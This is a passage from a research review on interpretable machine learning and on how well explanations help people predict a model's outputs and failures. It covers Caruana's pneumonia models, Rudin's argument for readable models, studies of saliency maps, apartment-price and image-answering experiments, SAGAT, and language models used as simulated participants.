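Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients. The model has a graph of how risk changes with each factor, plus a few graphs for pairs of factors, and adds up the values from all of them. It scored 0.857, against 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods based on decision trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison does not include a neural network, but one with the earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would score roughly the same as the readable model.

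The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the work, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. The researchers' caution was therefore reasonable, and the episode shows that a readable model can miss patterns that a separate opaque model has learned.

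Readable models also become harder to check as they grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the same method produced a model with 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Engineers can add explanations to an existing opaque model and use them to look for patterns like the asthma rule. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether this works when the engineer does not know what to look for.

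Researchers trained image classifiers to rely on spurious cues, which have no real connection to the task. For one classifier, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that it could identify the age group by finding the tag. Other classifiers learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on its cue, the researchers added the cue to other images and checked that the classifier usually switched to the associated class.

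They then tried three kinds of explanation: saliency maps (also called heatmaps), concept tests (which measure how strongly a user-chosen concept affects the output), and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The heatmaps highlighted the hospital tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that did not use it, which could lead an engineer to reject a good model. They were unreliable for the blurred background. The concept tests produced fewer false alarms and could identify the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them.

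The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about spurious cues, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt. However, 3 is the middle of the scale, and the ranking of training images also lowered the median for a sound classifier to 3. Even among those warned, only people using concept tests rejected the defective classifier, with a median of 2.

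Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of several cues, they used images of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another program to use the networks' explanations to tell the two groups apart. When the cue was a small square in the corner, the program was right 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

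This suggests that software could find defects that people miss in the same explanations. But the program had learned from labelled examples of networks with that particular cue, and an engineer looking for an unsuspected cue has no such examples.

### Finding flaws through queries alone

An auditor can also look for defects without seeing the internals. Someone testing the pneumonia network could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compared the predictions. Liu and Yang tested a much larger version of this approach in November 2026 (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, 2026).

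They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict how patients would fare after six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 32 models. Some flaws reversed the effect of an established risk factor, much like the asthma error. Others lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients, or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. The flaws were mostly large. For example, if the original model predicted a 20% risk for a patient in an affected subgroup, the flawed copy predicted about 8%.

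OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times with only black-box access. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so this is effectively 23 of 24 flawed models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, such as a slight step in a model that works in steps. However, 15% of the checkable reports described problems that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

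In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was first on the list, which would save an engineer a lot of sorting. But runs on sound models produced more reports, about 17 each compared with 10 for flawed models. In 11 of the 24 runs on sound models, the check could not find the first problem listed. An engineer would therefore have to test each report on the model before changing anything.

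The audit weakens the case that engineers need to read a model to fix it. In a side test, giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the neural networks barely improved its description of what they computed. But its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote with the same knowledge, plus a list of established risk factors, found all 24 flaws. Neither result shows how many flaws an auditor would find without being told what kinds to look for, the harder task that Adebayo and colleagues studied. The stroke models also had only 25 named inputs, while a camera image has far more inputs, and no single pixel means anything on its own.

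### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that are readable by design for decisions that seriously affect people. An explanation added afterwards is a second model that approximates the first. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

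Rudin rejects the common objection that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, particularly for structured data, such as tables in which every column has a clear meaning. For example, COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

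Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set and argues that if it is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. This is a reason to search for an accurate readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a given task.

Readability can also improve accuracy over time. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find data errors and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

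Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy, and acknowledges that this would probably rule out nearly all opaque models for such decisions. That seems too strict, because failing to find such a readable model does not prove that none exists. Rudin's more modest alternative would require companies to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would at least show buyers how much accuracy, if any, they gain by accepting an opaque model.

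### What readability costs in accuracy

If a readable model gives different outputs from the opaque one it replaces, the trigger rate changes too. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the same type of model as the 2015 pneumonia model, with two opaque methods on four collections of tabular datasets. The opaque methods are XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabICLv2, a large network trained in advance on tabular prediction. The paper also tests its own method, TICL³, which makes each prediction with a simple weighted sum.

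| Collection | EBM (readable) | XGBoost (opaque) | TICL³ (partly readable) | TabICLv2 (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 84.0% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 86.5% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 77.9% | 79.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 82.5% | 81.6% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

The EBM performs about as well as XGBoost, as Rudin would expect, but its error rate is 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points higher than TabICLv2's. The gap is largest on TALENT, where the error rates are 22.1% and 17.0%. If every error counts as a failure of equal weight, the EBM's greater readability would have to reduce the rest of the harm formula by about 23% to offset that gap. The comparison used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so the gaps may differ on larger datasets.

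TICL³ comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2, but is less readable than its weighted sum suggests. It uses TabICLv2 to choose similar past cases, then fits the weights to them. The weights do not show how each input affected that choice. A hospital could see a weight of zero for asthma even though asthma had influenced the prediction by affecting which cases were chosen.

Images are harder because single pixels have no useful meaning. Rudin addresses this with a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a particular bird. Early versions were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. Another approach is the concept bottleneck model, which scores human concepts such as "curved beak", then predicts the species from those scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that these models often lose accuracy,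 and that developers have reduced the loss by letting extra information bypass the concepts, which makes the models less interpretable.

Some of the information can also be hidden in the concept scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard set of bird photographs on which concept bottleneck models often exceed 70% accuracy. Predictors that received only the human concept labels for each photograph reached about 37%, though those labels are noisy, so the figure is not a strict limit. When the researchers restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, some scores for the wings or tail relied on the bird's head. An operator who saw "striped wing" on a display could therefore be reading a prediction of the species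 instead of a description of the wing.

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that language models readable by design typically do worse on large, complex tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a more promising result. Its model, which has 8 billion adjustable numbers and passes its output through human concepts, came on average within about 10% of the benchmark results of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the loss in performance from adding the concepts did not grow with scale. However, a comparison among models of that size doesn't show how large the loss would be in the most capable ones.

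### Comparing incident rates

Neither Rudin nor any of the replies on accuracy compares how often opaque and transparent systems cause harm in use, which would be the most direct evidence. Rudin describes individual cases, including typing errors in COMPAS forms that affected bail decisions, and a commercial model that rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires when other models showed it was dangerous. The cause of the air-quality error is unknown. COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret, and Rudin thinks people could probably interpret it if the company published it. Even then, typing errors would be easy to make on a form with 130 questions.

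Comparing raw incident counts would be misleading because developers tend to use opaque networks for harder tasks such as vision. Transparent systems might also produce more incident reports because people can see what went wrong. In a fair comparison, both kinds of system would do the same job under the same conditions, with the same reporting rules.

Researchers would also need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the illustrative harm rates of 0.00025 and 0.00012 at the usual 5% significance level, they would have to observe about 170,000 uses of each system.

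## How the ability to predict failures is measured

Few experiments can run for 170,000 uses and count the accidents. Researchers usually measure an earlier step instead: whether people can predict what a system will do. The basic measure is a subtraction:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A prediction counts as accurate if it matches the system's output, even when that output is wrong. If someone correctly predicts 62 of 100 outputs without explanations and 70 of 100 with them, their accuracy has risen by 8 percentage points.

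People's ratings of whether an explanation helped them are easier to collect than their predictions, but are a poor substitute. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected both, using a rating scale from 1 to 7, and found no evidence that better-rated explanations led to better predictions. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates plausibility (whether an explanation seems convincing) from utility (whether it helps someone achieve a goal), and both from faithfulness.

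### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. With the pedestrian detector, the participant would look at a street photograph and predict whether the detector will report a person. Hase and Bansal ran this test with two models, one that labels film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The test had four phases. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases, reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the new cases again.

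In Hase and Bansal's study, participants never saw an explanation of a case they had to predict, because many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, approximates a model around one input with a short weighted sum, and participants who see this explanation also see the predicted output. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that explained the cases participants were predicting. High scores in such tests may only show that participants read the output in the explanation.

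Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the last phase to the explanations alone. This claim is slightly too strong, since participants had also studied every example twice and attempted every case twice. A control group that repeated the phases without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

A participant can also score well without learning anything about the model. The film-review model was right 81% of the time, so someone who judged every review in an ordinary sample correctly would match the model 81% of the time. People seem to do something like this. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) finds that participants expect an AI to be mostly correct, and proposes that they predict its behaviour by projecting their own beliefs onto it. Hase and Bansal made this strategy useless by choosing a sample in which the model was wrong half the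 time.

Scores can also be misleadingly low. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some had trouble remembering them. A low score may mean that people forgot a good explanation, although operators also have to remember what they have learned.

### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the output would be if the input were changed in a given way. For instance, the participant sees that a detector has found a person in a photograph, then predicts whether it would still find that person if they wore a long coat.

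Hase and Bansal asked participants to predict how a model would label edited reviews. The model labelled one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", positive, and gave the same label to the edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". With two of the kinds of explanation they tested, correct answers for this edit rose from three out of six to five out of six. Participants could see the explanation of the original review while making their prediction, because it did not directly reveal the answer for the edited one. Half of all the edits left the output unchanged, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

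In the test Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, participants make the edits themselves. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this version. The participant changes one attribute of the input and succeeds if the model's output changes. This tests whether people know what the model responds to, but an extreme edit may change the output even if the participant doesn't know how large a change is needed. Hase and Bansal chose the edits for participants because this is easier to do on a large scale.

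Neither version shows how well people would do with changes that occur naturally. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their edited reviews are unlike real ones. One, for example, says that a film "looks a funny moment or two". Still, edits let researchers deliberately add a rare condition, such as low sun.

### Failure prediction and the base rate

In failure prediction, the participant sees a case and predicts whether the system will get it right. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) used this task with a system that answers questions about images. In an informal comparison, a researcher who worked on such systems was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a computer-vision researcher who did not. The comparison included only two people, but it suggests that the score depends on familiarity with the system as well as on any explanation.

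An 80% score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the system fails (the base rate). Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A participant who always predicts that it will be right scores 90% but foresees no failures. Another participant who foresees 7 of the 10 failures but raises 18 false alarms scores 79%.

Researchers can correct this problem by reporting two separate rates. The hit rate is the share of failures that the participant predicts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the participant wrongly predicts will be failures. Researchers can also balance the sample so that the system is wrong in half of the cases.

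| | Always answers "right" | Expects some failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 cases | 90% | 79% |
| Hit rate | 0 of 10 (0%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 90 (0%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Accuracy if half the cases were failures | 50% | 75% |

The last row assumes that each participant's rates stay the same in the balanced sample, which puts the second participant clearly ahead. In the original sample, whether the second participant is more useful depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Ten misses are worse than three misses and 18 false alarms if one miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, as a missed pedestrian certainly is.

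Balancing also has drawbacks. Hase and Bansal's participants knew that the model was wrong half the time, but an operator expects a system to work and may stop looking for failures. A balanced sample also makes predictions of failure look more reliable than they would be in use. If the system fails once in 1,000 cases, someone with the second participant's rates would raise about 285 false alarms for every failure they correctly predicted. A driver who prepared for failure that often would probably soon stop doing so.

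The measured gain from an explanation also depends on how many of the sampled outputs are wrong. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* finds that explanations help people more when the AI is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 20 points on wrong outputs and does nothing for right ones. The overall gain is 10 points in a balanced sample but only 2 points when the system is right 90% of the time. Reporting results separately for right and wrong outputs avoids this dependence on the sample.

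### Predicting outputs without foreseeing failures

If a system has only two possible outputs and the participant knows the right answer, predicting the output is the same as predicting whether it will be right. Most real work doesn't meet both conditions. A doctor might correctly predict that the 1990s pneumonia model would rate an asthmatic patient as low-risk without realising that this rating was dangerous. A driver may expect trouble in fog without knowing whether they will need to brake or accelerate.

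Average accuracy can also rise while the ability to foresee failures gets worse. Suppose a car brakes for no reason on 10 of 1,000 stretches of road. Before an explanation, a driver correctly predicts what the car will do on 950 of the 990 ordinary stretches and 2 of the 10 bad ones, which is 95.2% overall. After an explanation of how the car normally follows traffic, the driver is right about 980 of the ordinary stretches but none of the bad ones. Overall accuracy is now 98%, a gain of 2.8 points on the basic measure.

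The explanation here is accurate and has improved the driver's mental model of ordinary driving. But it doesn't cover the rare trigger, and may have made the driver more confident that there isn't one. To detect this, researchers need to score predictions separately for cases where the system fails, preferably for each failure mode.

### Correcting wrong advice

In an error-correction test, the participant sees a case together with the system's advice and then makes the decision, aiming to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Final accuracy alone has the same base-rate problem, since someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need to report how often participants rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice.

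Researchers cannot tell even from these rates why someone rejected the advice. A radiologist who already knew the answer may overrule a wrong suggestion without using the explanation. Researchers can check for this by asking for an answer before showing the advice, but people who have already given an answer may be less willing to change it.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants estimated people's ages from photographs, and those who saw a model's prediction were about two years more accurate on average. The prediction generally helped people whose own estimate was poor, but it could make estimates worse when the person was accurate and the model was not. Average accuracy can therefore improve even if people do worse in the cases where an operator is supposed to catch the system's errors.

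Adding an explanation to the prediction made no significant difference. If the researchers had compared explained predictions only with no prediction, they could have credited the explanations with an improvement of about two years that came from the predictions. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare the same advice with and without it.

### Freezing the task

All of these tests present one case at a time, whereas an operator follows a situation that keeps changing. Human-factors researchers study this through situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Prediction belongs to the third level but usually depends on the other two.

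The best-known measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes the procedure for pilots. The experimenter stops a flight simulator at a random moment and blanks all the displays. The pilot answers questions about the situation, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's actual state. In a car simulator, the questions might cover what is in the next lane, why the car has just slowed down and what it will do at the next bridge. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that each question should matter to the operator's task and have an answer that is clearly right or wrong.

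Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, adapted the technique to study explanations. Their 48 participants watched a person and a software robot build a house in the video game Minecraft. Each participant watched about ten minutes of play with no explanation of the robot's decisions, about ten with a short status message, and about ten with a diagram of the robot's decision rules. The display stopped every two minutes for three questions at each level. The third-level questions in effect tested forward and counterfactual simulation during the task, asking what the robot would do next, what it would do if its inputs were different, and what inputs would produce a desired action.

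The questions had two to four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% to 50% of the time. The game stopped every two minutes instead of at the usual random times, which may have let people prepare for the next stop. Because participants watched the game instead of playing it, they had more attention to spare than an operator would.

More evidence supports SAGAT than rival measures. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews. In one analysis it cites, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These figures are encouraging only if the researchers were right to expect a difference. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) is sparse and mixed. People's ratings of their own situation awareness mostly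 do not correlate with their SAGAT scores, perhaps because the ratings reflect confidence and workload.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping the task changes it. Endsley, who developed the technique, reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* that two studies had found it was not intrusive. The reviews that Moens and colleagues cite contradict this. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the task running and the displays on, and also times the answers, but it detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any. SPAM may still be more practical on a real road, where nobody can freeze the traffic.

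An operator can score well on SAGAT and still not foresee a failure, because random stops rarely coincide with the signs of one. If those signs last ten seconds in an hour-long simulation, five random stops have about a 1.4% chance of catching them. Experimenters can deliberately stop the simulation while the signs are present, provided they also stop it at many ordinary moments so that operators cannot treat a stop as a warning. The score also does not measure whether the operator would have acted in time, since the simulation is paused while they answer.

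### Language models in place of participants

Human experiments are slow and imprecise. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students, and their estimates for each kind of explanation still had margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points. Researchers have therefore tried using software in place of human participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared algorithmic agents with people on three tasks, including forward simulation. The agents were supposed to do better with the explanations that helped people than with the others.

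Language models make this much easier, because they can read the same instructions and explanations as a person. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare explanations made of human-readable concepts. The language model, called the simulator, first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the model under study. It then sees examples of that model's outputs, with or without an explanation of each. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs for new cases without explanations. Its score is the share of predictions that match the actual outputs. Running GPT-4o-mini on 24,560 experimental settings cost about $7, which is less than Hase and Bansal paid each student for half an hour.

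Three simulators ranked the explanation methods similarly, but Poché and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank them in the same order. When the classes had their real names, the explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores. The researchers suspected that the model was doing the classification itself and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran tests that replaced names such as "surgeon" with anonymous labels such as "Class_0".

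*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), which has the same lead author as the earlier study, examined the suspected shortcut. It repeated the experiment with four newer simulators and six text datasets, and added two other kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written reasons. The sample was balanced, so always giving the true label would score about 0.5. Yet simulators given only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the model's outputs, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

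The score in a balanced sample is the average of two rates: how often the simulator matches the model when the model is right, and how often it matches when the model is wrong. Since the first rate can't exceed 100%, a score of 0.7 means the second is at least 40%. The simulators therefore reproduced at least 40% of the model's mistakes without any information about the model, possibly because both make errors on the same ambiguous texts. Balancing the sample is not enough by itself, because the score without an explanation can still be well above 50%.

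The shortcut was clearest on IMDB, a set of film reviews. Given only the class names, every simulator matched the true labels more than 90% of the time but matched the model's outputs only 45% to 53% of the time, about what someone would score by judging the reviews and ignoring the model. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

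Concept explanations helped a little, generally raising the scores of three of the four simulators by one to three points. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. For a model that sorts biographies by profession, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the label. Both methods averaged 0.712 on that group of professions. The scores are therefore a weak guide to which explanation is better, though they do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations.

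Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. The 2026 team tested a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class. With real labels, it scored almost exactly the same as no explanation, but with anonymous labels it scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best genuine method. Telling the simulator that Class_0 is associated with "surgeon" lets it go back to classifying the texts itself, without showing why the model mistakes a physician for a surgeon. Replacing the class names inside the explanations would not fully solve this, since a phrase like "operating theatre" would also reveal the class.

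Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline whenever labels are anonymous, alongside the usual baseline without an explanation. They also recommend:

- including extra cases that the model gets wrong
- choosing new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve by itself
- using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting each separately
- repeating the test with enough different samples to give stable results, and reporting the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.

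The extra errors matter most for failure prediction, because they are the cases in which knowing the right answer does not help.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were far weaker than the best current models. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, or it might just be better at solving the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applies the with-minus-without measure using a larger model, GPT-5-mini, as the predictor. Tests with a simulator can show at most that an explanation contains useful information. Experiments with drivers are needed to find out whether a tired driver can use that information.

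### A checklist for judging a study

Mueller and colleagues urged researchers to report their participants, procedures, measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. Five questions matter most in judging a claim that explanations help people foresee failures.

1. **Who took part?** Hase and Bansal's students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. They may understand a weighted sum better than most drivers do, but know less about a particular machine than its regular operator. If the participants were language models, the result is a reason to run a human study and cannot replace one.

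2. **How many real failures were there?** If someone foresees 7 of 10 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 35 of 50 it narrows to about 55% to 82%. Fifty examples of one failure mode still say little about any other.

3. **Were the failures new to the participant?** People can remember a failure they have already seen. A harder and more useful test includes failure modes that were absent from the examples and explanations.

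4. **Was there time pressure?** Hase and Bansal let people read the explanations at their own pace. That suits an auditor better than a driver.

5. **What was the comparison?** It should be the same cases and the same advice, without the explanation. A second comparison with an uninformative explanation of similar length helps to rule out the possibility that people simply paid more attention because they had something extra to read.

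## Experiments in which people predict a model from its explanation

Most of the large experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior date from 2018 to 2021. They used price formulas, image classifiers and small text classifiers. Researchers have since turned to language models that explain their own answers, and have begun to control how accurate an explanation is. In both periods, explanations sometimes helped people predict a model's ordinary outputs. There is much less evidence that they help people foresee its failures.

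### Apartment prices with the formula on view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave people a model simple enough to work out by hand. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, with one fixed number (a coefficient) for each fact it used.

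The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and people could either see the coefficients or not. The researchers matched the two-fact and eight-fact versions so that their rounded predictions were the same for every apartment but one. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary, but the last two had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The model overpriced both because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

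People who saw the two-coefficient formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw none, although the researchers had not planned to compare those two groups.

Knowing the formula did not lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. Yet participants who saw the two-coefficient formula deviated from their model's predictions as much as those given the eight-fact model with hidden coefficients.

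On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price, but it left their estimates further from the actual sale price. The group with no model did best on that apartment.

A second experiment with 750 people divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same.

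### Information overload and anchoring

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's large errors about as well as everyone else.

One of the two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed is information overload. A screen full of coefficients draws attention away from the apartment, so people don't notice that it has more bathrooms than bedrooms. Estimating the price first makes them look at the apartment.

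The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who knew the formula had guessed accurately, so they started from a high number when the model was going to overprice an apartment. People who did not know it seem to have assumed, wrongly, that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they started lower. If this is right, people who knew the formula corrected the model's errors less well because they had predicted its output accurately.

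The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step. It used only the two-fact model. For two three-bathroom apartments, half the participants saw a red message warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't, as before. With the message, the difference disappeared for one apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the other, which was only 350 square feet.

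This supports the overload account but does not establish it. The message also asked people to consider the unusual layout when predicting, so they may have taken it as an instruction to lower their estimates. The researchers also knew which apartments to flag. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but this would help only if that model classified the cases that cause failures as unusual, which it might not do for a shadow on a sunny road.

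A pilot for the third experiment suggests another drawback. People who had learned the two-coefficient formula gave estimates closer to the model's prediction even before seeing that prediction, probably because they had started to price apartments the same way. An operator who absorbs a model's logic may therefore judge its output less independently.

Visible coefficients may still help people anticipate failures, despite these results. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients and noticing how much the model added to the predicted price for an extra bathroom. They had time, expertise and a reason to look for faults, whereas the participants were members of the public earning $1 to $2.50 for the whole task. The experiments also covered only one simple model, and all the odd apartments involved the same flaw.

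### Practice with feedback

Operators can also learn about a system by watching it work. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* compared this with showing people explanations, using a system that answers questions about images. Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 different images, the first 50 for practice and the other 50 as the test. Some workers predicted whether the system would be right, and others predicted its exact answer.

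| Prediction | Simple rule | Workers without feedback | Workers with feedback during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system is right | 58% (always "right") | 63% | 76% |
| The system's exact answer | 31% (its usual answer to that question) | 21% | 51% |

People learned the system's habits from feedback. For example, it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and it was bad at counting people.

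The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart that showed the system's confidence in its five most likely answers but not the answers themselves. Another marked the parts of the image and the words of the question that the system weighted most. The third, Grad-CAM, uses a network's internal layers to produce a heat map of the image regions that most support a given answer. None made a significant difference, whether or not people also received feedback.

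The bar charts probably contained little useful information. A program trained to predict failures from the same five confidence values was correct only 61% of the time, barely better than always predicting that the model would be right. The heat maps contained more information. A program that used them together with the question reached 73%, compared with 65% for one that used general image features instead. But the programs learned from far more than 50 examples, and people with feedback already did better than 73% without the maps.

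This system was wrong about 42% of the time, so workers saw many failures in 50 images. A driver whose car brakes for no reason once in a thousand trips would get almost no practice at predicting it. Workers also practised on the same question they were later tested on, so the experiment does not show whether they could foresee a kind of failure they had never seen.

### Heat maps

Heat maps and LIME's weighted sums are both feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

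*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested whether heat maps help people understand a classifier's mistakes. Participants saw an image and its correct label, knew that the classifier had mislabelled it, and guessed which of five labels the classifier had given. One group also saw five maps for each image. Three came from a method that looks for a set share of the image (20%, 40% or 50%) that is enough to preserve the classifier's output, and blacks out the rest. The fourth was a Grad-CAM map. The fifth came from SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, averaged over many slightly noisy copies of the image.

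The maps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them, but the two conditions used different images and most workers took part in both. In the second experiment, both conditions used the same 200 images and no worker took part in both. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

The effect depended on the kind of mistake. When the classifier had confused two similar-looking things, the maps reduced participants' accuracy from 84% to 66%. When it had apparently relied on the background, for example by labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when there was no curtain, their accuracy fell from 59% to 41%, though this category had only 18 images. Accuracy rose by a few points when the classifier had looked at only part of an object or at the wrong object, but these gains could easily be due to chance.

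The test's design may explain part of the loss. The four other options were random labels from a list of about 1,000, so people could often succeed by choosing whatever the object most resembled. The maps may have distracted them from this shortcut. People also knew that the model had failed on every image, so the experiment measured whether they could identify the mistake, not whether they could anticipate one.

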